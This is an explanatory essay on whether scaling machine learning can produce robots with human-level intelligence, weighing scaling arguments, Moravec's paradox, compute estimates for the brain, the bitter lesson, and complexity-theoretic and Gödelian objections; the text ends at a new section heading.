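# Can scaling computational learning produce robots with human-level intelligence, or is a new framework of intelligence needed?

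## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to follow the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by perceiving, thinking and learning. Nearly all of it runs as computer programs. In older programs, people wrote the rules by hand; in most of today's, the computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its output fits the examples. Both count as computational AI. Robotics adds a body, with sensors to perceive its surroundings and motors to act on them. Computer programs now solve olympiad mathematics problems, yet no robot can take over the ordinary work of a household. Some researchers think this is because robots need more data and computing power, while others think the field started from a wrong idea of what intelligence is.

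### The two positions

Supporters of scaling argue that if the brain works by computing, and a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, then some program would give a computer the abilities of a person. Nobody knows how to write that program by hand, so they want a learning system to arrive at it from more examples and more computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds learning systems for robots, applies this view to robots and attributes their clumsiness to missing data. The web holds plenty of text, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone can do it without quite being able to say how. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly predicts that machines will become fluent with language and other symbols through rich social experience and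 powerful learning algorithms.

The opposing position is that symbolic AI (programs that apply explicit rules to explicit symbols) and learning-based AI (today mostly neural networks) both make the mistake of aiming for the right behaviour and treating whatever produces it as intelligence. The sharpest critics call both branches behaviourist, after the school of psychology that explained minds through behaviour. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) argues that deep learning approximates behaviours and symbolic AI abstracts them, and that in each case a designer has chosen the target behaviours beforehand. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Hoffmann and Patni (2025) argue that robots running on today's language and image models are only weakly embodied, meaning that the body plays too small a part in their intelligence, and that these robots inherit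 some of the problems of symbolic AI. Critics of this kind first want a framework, a general account of what intelligence is and which processes produce it, that someone could then use to design a machine.

### Four separate claims

People on both sides often argue as if the case for scaling were a single claim. It contains four:

1. Human-level machines are possible in principle.
2. Some computer program would be enough to make one.
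3. Scaling present learning methods will find that program.
4. It will happen soon.

Someone can accept that such machines are possible and still deny that a program is enough. They might hold, for instance, that intelligence depends on the chemistry of a living body, which a program could describe without having. Even if some program would be enough, showing that scaling would find it takes much more. Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, noted that a universal computer can carry out any realisable computation provided that somebody specifies it. Universality does not help anyone write that specification. Park (2021), in *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that a program would suffice, but expects the software to need "a few more breakthroughs" and proposes a new design based on the brain's cortex.

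A person could be right about the method and still be wrong by decades about the timing. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. He now says at least six, because learning systems did household tasks sooner than he expected. But he also points out that Waymo's driverless cars were on the roads in 2009 and that he could not buy a ride until 2024.

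The four claims also need different evidence. A theorem about what computers can compute supports, at most, the claim that some program would suffice. Measurements of how learning systems improve are relevant to the claim about scaling. Predicting a date also requires a rate of progress and an estimate of how much remains to be done.

### What a human-level robot would have to do

A human-level robot can do, and learn to do, the range of physical and mental tasks that an ordinary adult can. Park gives a usable test, which is whether a robot can provide the services of a human butler. For example, if someone asks for a dish the robot has never made, it must find a recipe on the internet and learn to cook it, turning the text into movements that work in that kitchen with the pans available.

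Park also offers a formal definition, which is less convincing. He calls the mapping from what an agent senses to what it does its behaviour policy. An agent has human-level intelligence if, for every experience it could have, some description in symbols would change its policy just as the experience itself would. For example, a person who hears that cola tastes good will choose it next time, just as a person who tried it and liked it would. But people fail this test when they learn to swim or play the violin. As Physical Intelligence remarks, instructions for such skills are hardly more than a starting point, and the student still has to practise. This objection does not apply to the butler, which is allowed to burn its first attempt. Park defines intelligence through behaviour even though he wants a new design, so people who favour scaling are not the only ones who do this.

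In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson adds chores that show the physical demands on a robot. One is to carry a coffee table through a door with a person. The person walks forwards, so the robot has to walk backwards and open the door while holding its end of the table. Another is to pull the bag out of a bin, take it down some steps and through a gate, and bring the large bin to the kerb. The hardest is to get into a car and fasten the seat belt. Engineers could train a robot for each of these chores separately and still not have a human-level robot, because an adult can also do chores that aren't on the list.

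In screen work, a program receives text or images and returns text or code. The task doesn't change while the program computes, and a person can usually delete a bad draft. But a robot carrying a table through a doorway has to judge positions and forces while everything moves, and it cannot undo dropping the table. A program could therefore match experts at office work and still fall well short of what a human-level robot needs. This is one reason to check whether a survey's definition of human-level AI includes physical work.

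Hardware complicates any judgment of a robot's intelligence, because a robot may fail a task for lack of a better hand. Park's judgment that the hardware is "almost ready", based on demonstrations of two humanoid robots, Atlas and Sophia, seems too generous. When Physical Intelligence tried Holson's first set of tasks, its robot could not turn a dress shirt right side out because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Holson also told Scientific American that touch sensors remain far behind cameras.

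### Symbolic AI and learning-based AI

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, trace both approaches to the early 1950s. One group saw the computer as a device for manipulating symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other saw it as a way to imitate networks of neurons and took learning as its model.

Newell and Simon stated the symbolic approach precisely. They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, called an expression. A physical symbol system holds a collection of expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Two further conditions connect the system to the world and to action. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression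 designates a process that the system can carry out. Their hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Necessary means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Sufficient means that engineers could organise any large enough symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and said they knew no way to prove it by logic.

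The Stanford Research Institute used this approach in Shakey, a robot it built around 1970. *Mobile Robots* (Moravec, 1984) describes Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, which stored each action with the conditions it required and its effects. If Shakey was told to push a block that sat on a platform, STRIPS could work out that the robot had to be on the platform, that it needed a ramp to get there, and that it therefore had to push a wedge against the platform first. Shakey carried out the sequence only piecemeal, and it took about an hour to find a block and a ramp by sight in a simple scene.

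The word "symbol" can be read broadly or narrowly. If it covers any 0 or 1 in a computer's memory, then, as the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* observes, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can be digitised. Every neural network on a computer would then count in its favour. Newell and Simon used the word more narrowly, for symbols that designate something, so the success of a network whose individual numbers stand for nothing in particular would not obviously support their hypothesis.

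Learning-based AI starts from examples. The smallest possible network has one input, one output and one connection between them. Such a network could set how hard a robot hand grips a cup, given the cup's mass. Its output is the input multiplied by the strength of the connection, *w*. Suppose a 200-gram cup (an input of 2, in hundreds of grams) needs a grip of 6 newtons. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the grip is 4 newtons short. The squared error is (2*w* − 6)², and its slope at *w* = 1 is −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. The program raises *w* by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the shortfall 0.8. Another step takes *w* to 2.92 and the shortfall to 0.16, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3.

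Repeated correction produced the rule "three newtons per hundred grams" without anyone having to write it. One example cannot show whether the rule holds for a wet cup. Useful networks have many connections arranged in layers, so an early connection affects the output only through later ones. The standard way to correct such a network is back-propagation, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain in a footnote. Starting from the output, the program computes how changing each connection would alter the error, then adjusts the connection strengths to reduce it.

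Founders of both schools claimed success early. Simon declared in the 1950s that there were already machines that think, learn and create. By 1959 Frank Rosenblatt was calling his perceptron, an early neural network, the first machine capable of original ideas. These early claims are a reason to be cautious about confident timelines from either school.

### Scaling

Scaling means improving a learning system by making it larger while keeping its basic method. Engineers give it more examples, more connection strengths (parameters) and more computation for adjusting them. Researchers who measure the effect often find a scaling law, a formula that relates error to size. It is usually a power law, in which every tenfold increase in, say, data cuts the error by the same proportion. If each tenfold increase in data halves the error, a robot that drops 8 cups in 100 would need a thousand times as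 much data to drop only 1, because the error has to halve three times and each halving takes ten times the data.

Those numbers are invented, but Holson gave Scientific American a rough estimate from practice. Each step towards a more general robot seems to take about ten times more data, which turns days of collecting into weeks or months. This is an experienced engineer's impression, not a law. Even a well-measured scaling law describes error only on the kind of task the researchers tested. That error could fall smoothly while the robot kept failing at things its data never contained, as critics of scaling expect.

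### Three kinds of behaviourism

The charge that AI is behaviourist is hard to assess without knowing which kind of behaviourism it refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes three kinds.

Methodological behaviourism holds that psychology should study what organisms do and leave out private mental states and theories of inner information processing. John B. Watson started the programme in 1913.

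Psychological behaviourism, which B. F. Skinner developed most fully, is a theory of learning that explains behaviour through histories of stimulus, response and reward. For example, if a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on and food follows, it becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light is on. According to Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, the radical version assumes that no innate principles guide learning, that all learning happens through one general-purpose process, and that learning changes the link between stimuli and responses. He adds that many of these ideas still influence connectionism, the study of the mind through neural networks.

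Analytical behaviourism holds that words for mental states mean tendencies to behave in certain ways. On this view, saying that someone believes she has a dental appointment at two means that she tends to act in certain ways, such as turning up at two. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives what he considers the most telling objection. People ordinarily say that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. But if feeling jealous is the same thing as tending to behave that way, it cannot cause the tendency, since nothing causes itself.

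An engineer who scores a robot by counting folded shirts need not hold any of these doctrines. She is using behaviour as evidence, which the Stanford entry treats as something almost nobody could object to. Newell and Simon are harder to classify. They measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends, which sounds behaviourist, but they explained that ability by inner symbols and processes. They dismissed behaviourism as a rival that had never shown its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* recalls that the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s, psychology's turn towards inner processes, was presented as a revolt against behaviourism. A critic who calls symbolic AI behaviourist can hardly mean Skinner's theory of learning. The charge must be closer to the thesis about meaning, that AI researchers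 take "intelligent" to mean no more than "does the right things". Neural networks resemble Skinner's picture more closely, though they too have inner workings that researchers can inspect.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The observation that what is easy for people is often hard for robots is now called Moravec's paradox.

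The best illustration is his own robot, a wheeled machine with a camera that found its way through a cluttered space (Moravec, 1983, *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*). At each stop the camera slid along a short track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive points, matched them across the pictures and worked out their distances from how far they appeared to shift. It then planned a path that avoided them, drove the robot about a metre and began again. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, and a 20-metre course took about five hours. Yet chess, geometry and calculus programs had already run on weaker computers, as Moravec noted in 1984.

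Part of the reason is that sight requires so much computing. In his 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge at one point. At that rate, a program would need a billion instructions a second just to do the retina's share of the work. The Cart's computer could execute a million, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. Moravec also argued that people are superb at seeing and moving, and do not notice the effort, because natural selection has worked on those abilities for a billion years and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand.

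AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the pattern. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and if both are ignored, the remaining tasks are bound to look like a paradox. Recognising objects was a standard example of a task that is "hard" for computers until about 2012, when deep learning improved it dramatically. The criticism is fair, and it means that nobody can use the paradox to forecast which task computers will master next. The observation about robots still holds, however. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reported that humanoids that could do a backflip often still struggled with stairs or a glass of water.

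To critics of scaling, the difficulty suggests that physical skill needs something AI has left out, while Physical Intelligence attributes it to a lack of data. The company's evidence is an experiment in which it took a network already trained on many robot tasks and trained it a little more on each of Holson's household challenges, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out, usually with under nine hours of new data per task. The average success rate was 52%. A comparable model with no earlier robot training succeeded at none of the tasks after the same extra training. The company tested its own system and admits that its results were often inconsistent, but the gap is too wide for that to explain, so the earlier robot data clearly helped with new tasks. However, each new task still needed its own demonstrations, which are more than the recipe that Park's butler has to work from.

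## Theoretical arguments that computation will reach human level, and proofs offered against it

Physical Intelligence's experiment showed that earlier training helped one robot with new chores, but not how capable such training will make robots. Some writers argue from the nature of brains and computers that computation will reach human level, and some of their opponents claim to have proved that it will not. The arguments in favour start from physics, evolution, the speed of computer chips and the history of AI. Most of them support the claim that human-level machines are possible, but only the argument from history is directly about scaling.

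### Universality

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine could do the work of any other if its tape held a description of the other's rules. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, traces the idea of simulating a mind to the hypothesis of Turing and the logician Alonzo Church that this universal machine can compute every function people would naturally regard as computable. On this reasoning, if a computer can model the brain well enough, someone should be able to program it to act like a mind, but Bishop rejects that conclusion.

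Turing and Church were concerned with calculation of the kind a clerk could do with pencil, paper and a list of instructions. A brain is a physical object, so the argument needs a further principle that connects computation with physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed one in 1985, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a universal computer could simulate it, including everything it contributes to physical tasks such as carrying a coffee table through a door.

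The principle is a conjecture about the laws of physics. Deutsch argued that Turing's machine does not satisfy it exactly, but that a quantum computer would. An ordinary computer can approximate a quantum system to any accuracy, but the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the system. This slowdown matters little if, as most neuroscientists assume, thinking depends on neurons firing and not on delicate quantum states inside them. Neurons are noisy, so a simulation with errors smaller than the noise should be accurate enough.

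Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion without Deutsch's principle. They say that no physical law prevents anyone from building a system with much more computing power and intelligence than a brain. They also describe human-like general intelligence as a distant goal, which is consistent because physical law permits many things that nobody knows how to make. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line "possible in principle bakes no bread" to make this point.

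Universality implies that the right program exists, but training might not find it. Training adjusts the connection strengths of one network, and a network of a given design can represent only some programs. The one-connection network that learned to grip a cup could never learn to grip a wet cup harder, because it has no input for wetness. Larger networks can represent many more programs. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable connection strengths exist, but back-propagation might not reach them, or might need more examples than anyone could collect. Bishop quotes a similar warning from the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that for most tasks either no network of practical size exists or, if one does, it may not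 be learnable.

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, goes further and argues that neural networks cannot reach general intelligence at any scale, partly because present designs cannot reorganise their own structure. He is right that the approximation theorem supports scaling less than its advocates might hope. But the lack of a guarantee that networks will reach general intelligence does not show that they can't, and his argument that they can't is conceptual rather than a proof. Deutsch thinks universality establishes that human-level machines are possible, but believes AI research has lacked the philosophy it needs to build one.

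### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to get from possibility to prediction in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument from brain emulation runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

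He uses "emulating a brain" to mean simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly enough that the phrase "absent defeaters" does not excuse every failure. A war that closed the laboratories would be a defeater, but if researchers worked undisturbed for centuries and never found out how to emulate a brain, his second premise would be false. All the technical difficulty is therefore in that premise.

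There is some reason to doubt that brain emulation will work. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but decades later simulations still reproduced only parts of the worm's behaviour. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how the connections change with experience. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. However, these difficulties don't show that emulation will never work, and several centuries is a long time in which to solve them.

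Even if Chalmers is right about emulation, his argument doesn't support scaling. An emulator copies an adult's abilities from the brain, including learned skills such as cooking and carrying, so nobody has to find a learning method that could produce them. Emulation could succeed even if every robot company that relied on training failed.

His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. This argument is closer to scaling, because evolution also got its results from a simple procedure and an enormous number of trials. But evolution kept changing the design of the learner, whereas scaling keeps the basic method, and evolution had billions of years and a planet full of bodies to try out. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how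 hard it was to evolve. People would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if it fails to evolve almost everywhere else, so its success here is weak evidence that it was easy.

Chalmers discusses machine learning mainly as a way to go beyond human-level AI. If learning had produced a human-level machine, he argues, engineers could improve the learning algorithm, run it for longer and get something more capable. He was cautious about reaching human level in the first place, and wrote that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

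### How much computing power a brain needs

In a 1998 essay, Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, instructions a second to match the human brain. He started from the billion instructions a second that a program would need to do the retina's work, and multiplied by 100,000 because the whole brain is about that many times as large as the retina. Extending the past trend in computer prices, he predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

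Moravec's multiplication from the retina to the whole brain is the doubtful step. He compared them by volume. The retina has very roughly 100 million neurons, so the brain has only about 900 times as many, and multiplying by 900 instead gives 10¹² instructions a second. He also had to assume that tissue that plans a meal needs about as much computation per gram as tissue that detects edges.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate how much computation would match the brain's performance on tasks. One method counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetical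 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second to reproduce them all. After weighing this against other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

Chips have passed several of these marks. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, could do about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second at its peak, and the B200, announced in 2024, can do more than 2 × 10¹⁵. The comparison is rough, because Moravec's instructions and Nvidia's operations are different units and chips rarely run at their peak, but his forecast for hardware has held up well.

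Machines got much better at seeing, writing and recognising speech as the hardware improved, which fits Moravec's view that AI advances at about the pace of the computers available to researchers. But no human-level robot appeared when a single chip reached 10¹⁴ operations per second. Carlsmith had warned that his estimate was for a computer that already has the right software, which might be very hard to create.

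Matching the number of operations a brain performs while growing up has not been enough to produce human-level intelligence. A twenty-year-old has lived for about 630 million seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, their brain has done around 6 × 10²³ operations. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a program that writes text by predicting the next word, training the model took about 3 × 10²³, and companies have since trained far larger ones. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, but neither it nor its larger successors matched a twenty-year-old who can also cook, drive and move furniture. The person started with a brain shaped by evolution, and learned from acting in the world as well as from words.

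Slow chips therefore no longer explain well why no robot has human-level intelligence, unless the brain needs far more computation than Carlsmith's best guess. Even 10¹⁷ operations a second would take only about fifty B200s, and a laboratory that had a human-level program could already test it on them. The chips would not fit inside a robot, since each draws around a kilowatt while a whole brain draws about 20 watts, so the robot might have to connect to them by radio.

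### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin.

In Sutton's cases, researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, and the program improves for a while. Then progress slows, and a rival with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtakes it. In 1997 a computer that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical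 methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that used hand-designed features for edges and shapes. Sutton wrote that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He added that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

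This argument generalises from past cases in which training data was plentiful or quick to generate. Recorded speech and labelled pictures were plentiful, and a program can play millions of games of Go in a few days and know after each whether it won. A robot learning to get into a car has to practise in real time, and it may break the door. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s, raised a different objection in a reply called *A Better Lesson*, also from 2019. He argued that the networks that succeeded in vision contain a great deal of human design. For example, they apply the same detector at every position in a picture because their inventors knew that a cat is the same animal wherever it appears. On this reading, researchers learned to build in knowledge at a more useful level.

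Sutton himself doubts that language models, which learn to predict text, will lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal by which to judge whether an action was right. He was not sure whether they were an example of the bitter lesson, since they use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of a losing approach that relies on human knowledge.

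The robots that learned Holson's chores did so largely by copying demonstrations, so Sutton's doubt applies to them too. Someone can believe that more computation will beat hand-written knowledge and still think that companies are scaling the wrong kind of learning.

### A theorem that learning from human behaviour is intractable

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts arguments against language models into five kinds by the limit claimed: no program could compute what human-level intelligence requires, computing it would take too long, a machine could not learn it from data, a neural network could not represent it, or computation is the wrong kind of thing altogether. A mathematical proof of any of the first four would be stronger evidence than repeated failures of robots, because those failures might be temporary.

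The most ambitious recent proof is by van Rooij and colleagues. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for it exists, but they try to show that nobody could obtain such a program by learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations together with what people do in them, with no errors or irrelevant detail. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

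Her task is easy on paper. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, and people might do any of 5 of them in a given situation. A program that picks at random will choose a human-like behaviour 5% of the time. Dr Ingenia has only to find a program that does slightly better than this. In symbols, she needs an algorithm *A*, with a program no longer than some limit *K*, such that

Pr(*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

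Here *s* is a situation that *n* binary digits can describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must meet the same kind of limit. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning.

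They claim that it is intractable, meaning NP-hard. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*². NP is a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one would give fast methods for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this is unproven. In the worst cases, the known methods take a number of steps that grows exponentially. For an input of 100 digits, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

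The argument that AI-by-Learning is this hard uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver can draw examples that each pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. It must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the single digit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true.

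Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could use it like this:

1. Give the method the examples from the puzzle, as if the strings were situations and the single digits were behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does clearly better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

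The learning method will almost certainly find a program that does better than chance in one of its attempts if a perfect program exists, and it can't if every short program is useless. All the steps are quick, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. There is no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's method does not exist either.

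They conclude that any AI engineers make in the near future will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but behaves differently in a very large number of situations. They argue that splitting up the job would not help, because if engineers could quickly learn each part of human thinking and quickly join the parts, they would have a quick way to learn the whole. Their target is the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, and they say that anyone who makes this claim must have a tractable procedure for finding such an AI.

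### What Guerzhoy found in the proof

The logic of the puzzle is sound, but Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the first step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr Ingenia's method learns from examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to it, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves call the puzzle somewhat unnatural. A method that learns what people do in kitchens might be useless on Hirahara's strings of digits, in which case the solver could not use it to answer the puzzle.

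The proof works only if the method can learn from any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Guerzhoy agrees that no fast method can do that, but this has been widely known since the 1980s and isn't specific to human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and natural scenes have regularities that random dots lack. To prove that human behaviour is hard to learn, someone would have to describe its structure mathematically and show that the difficulty remains.

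Guerzhoy's most effective argument is that nothing in the proof's mathematics refers to people. A reader could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify them, though programs have classified them well since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to decide whether a picture is, on average, darker or lighter than mid-grey, which hardly needs learning. Since the same reasoning "proves" that these tasks are intractable, it can't be a good reason to think that human behaviour is.

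The underlying mistake is to assume that a particular case of a problem is as hard as the hardest cases. Guerzhoy illustrates this with a standard logic puzzle, in which a solver must choose which variables are true so that every condition in a list holds. The puzzle is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition mentions at most two variables. Whether a particular list is hard therefore depends on the conditions in it.

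One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out almost any procedure with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour would be the output of a secret code, which no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps, and is artificial if they do not. A robot butler, for example, does not need to guess what its employer will write in an unbreakable code to do its job well.

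Guerzhoy also points out that every learning method favours some patterns over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. For example, a network that applies the same detector across a whole picture has a bias that suits photographs. No bias is better than any other on arbitrary data, but human behaviour is not arbitrary, and a suitable bias might make it learnable. He adds that he has not proved that it is learnable, and that human-level AI might still never arrive.

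Children give a further reason to doubt the theorem's conclusion. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, then a newborn's brain is a computing system that learns to behave like a person in about twenty years, from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia could have, so at least one efficient learner exists. Van Rooij and colleagues could reasonably reply that evolution had already supplied most of what the newborn needs to learn this way, and that an engineer has no access to the result. But the difficulty would then lie in finding a good starting point, and a theorem about arbitrary data does not measure how hard that is.

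Even if the proof were successfully repaired, it would not show whether a Physical Intelligence robot needs ten times more data or a billion times more. NP-hardness describes how the computation needed in the worst cases grows as situations get larger, but not how much is needed for situations of a particular size.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human understanding is a form of computation, but the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that it is not. If he is right, no program can have human understanding, so learning cannot find one.

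The argument builds on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that if a set of mathematical rules is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be applied by a machine, then some true statement of arithmetic can't be proved from those rules. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician could still see that the statement is true, and so could do something that no machine following those rules could do. Penrose developed this argument in two books, and Bishop restates the version from *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

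It concerns computations that never stop. A computer programmed to search for an odd number that is the sum of several even numbers will run forever, and a mathematician can see why without running the program. Suppose a procedure *A* contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops.

1. List all the computations that act on a single number, and call them *C*₀, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. Given the numbers *p* and *n*, procedure *A* stops only when it has established that *C*ₚ(*n*) never stops.
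2. Give *A* the same number twice. *A*(*n*, *n*) now depends on a single number, so it must itself be somewhere in the list. Say it is *C*ₖ(*n*).
3. Choose *n* to be *k*. Then *A*(*k*, *k*) and *C*ₖ(*k*) are the same computation.
4. If this computation stops, then *A* has established that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So, if *A* makes no mistakes, the computation never stops.
5. *A* cannot establish this, because it would have to stop in order to do so.

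A mathematician who follows these steps knows that *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops. *A* was supposed to contain everything that mathematicians can establish, but it does not contain this fact. Penrose infers that no such procedure captures mathematical understanding.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has proved only that *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops if *A* is sound, meaning that *A* makes no mistakes. A machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the computation never stops, the mathematician must also know that *A* is sound. But *A* is meant to be the sum of her own methods, and people may be wrong about whether their methods are sound. Gottlob Frege, a very careful logician, spent years on a system for arithmetic in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. If human reasoning is inconsistent, the argument does not apply to it.

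Human reasoning might also be sound without anyone being able to prove it. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and a person could be in the same position. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas had shown, at most, that if people are machines, they cannot know which machines they are. In any case, nobody can read off the program of their own brain.

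Penrose's own wording leaves room for this. According to Bishop, he concludes that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound procedure to find out what is true. Bishop counts it in Penrose's favour that none of the critics in one collection of commentaries disputed that conclusion. But a supporter of computation can accept it, since a brain could run a procedure that is unsound, or one that is sound but that no one can know to be sound. Penrose argues separately that natural selection or machine learning could not have produced such a procedure, and his case depends on those arguments. Bishop's paper does not cover them. Bishop also cites the philosopher John Burgess, who remarked that logicians do not all agree on where exactly the fallacy lies. That is true, but disagreement about which step fails is poor evidence that every step holds.

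If thinking involved something that no computer can reproduce, the universality argument would also fail, because the brain would be a physical system that violates Deutsch's principle. Penrose has suggested that this something comes from undiscovered physics, acting through quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these quantum states would last far less than a billionth of a second, much too short a time to affect a neuron. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation, but they have not shown that the brain computes anything a computer cannot.

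### Bishop's argument about consciousness

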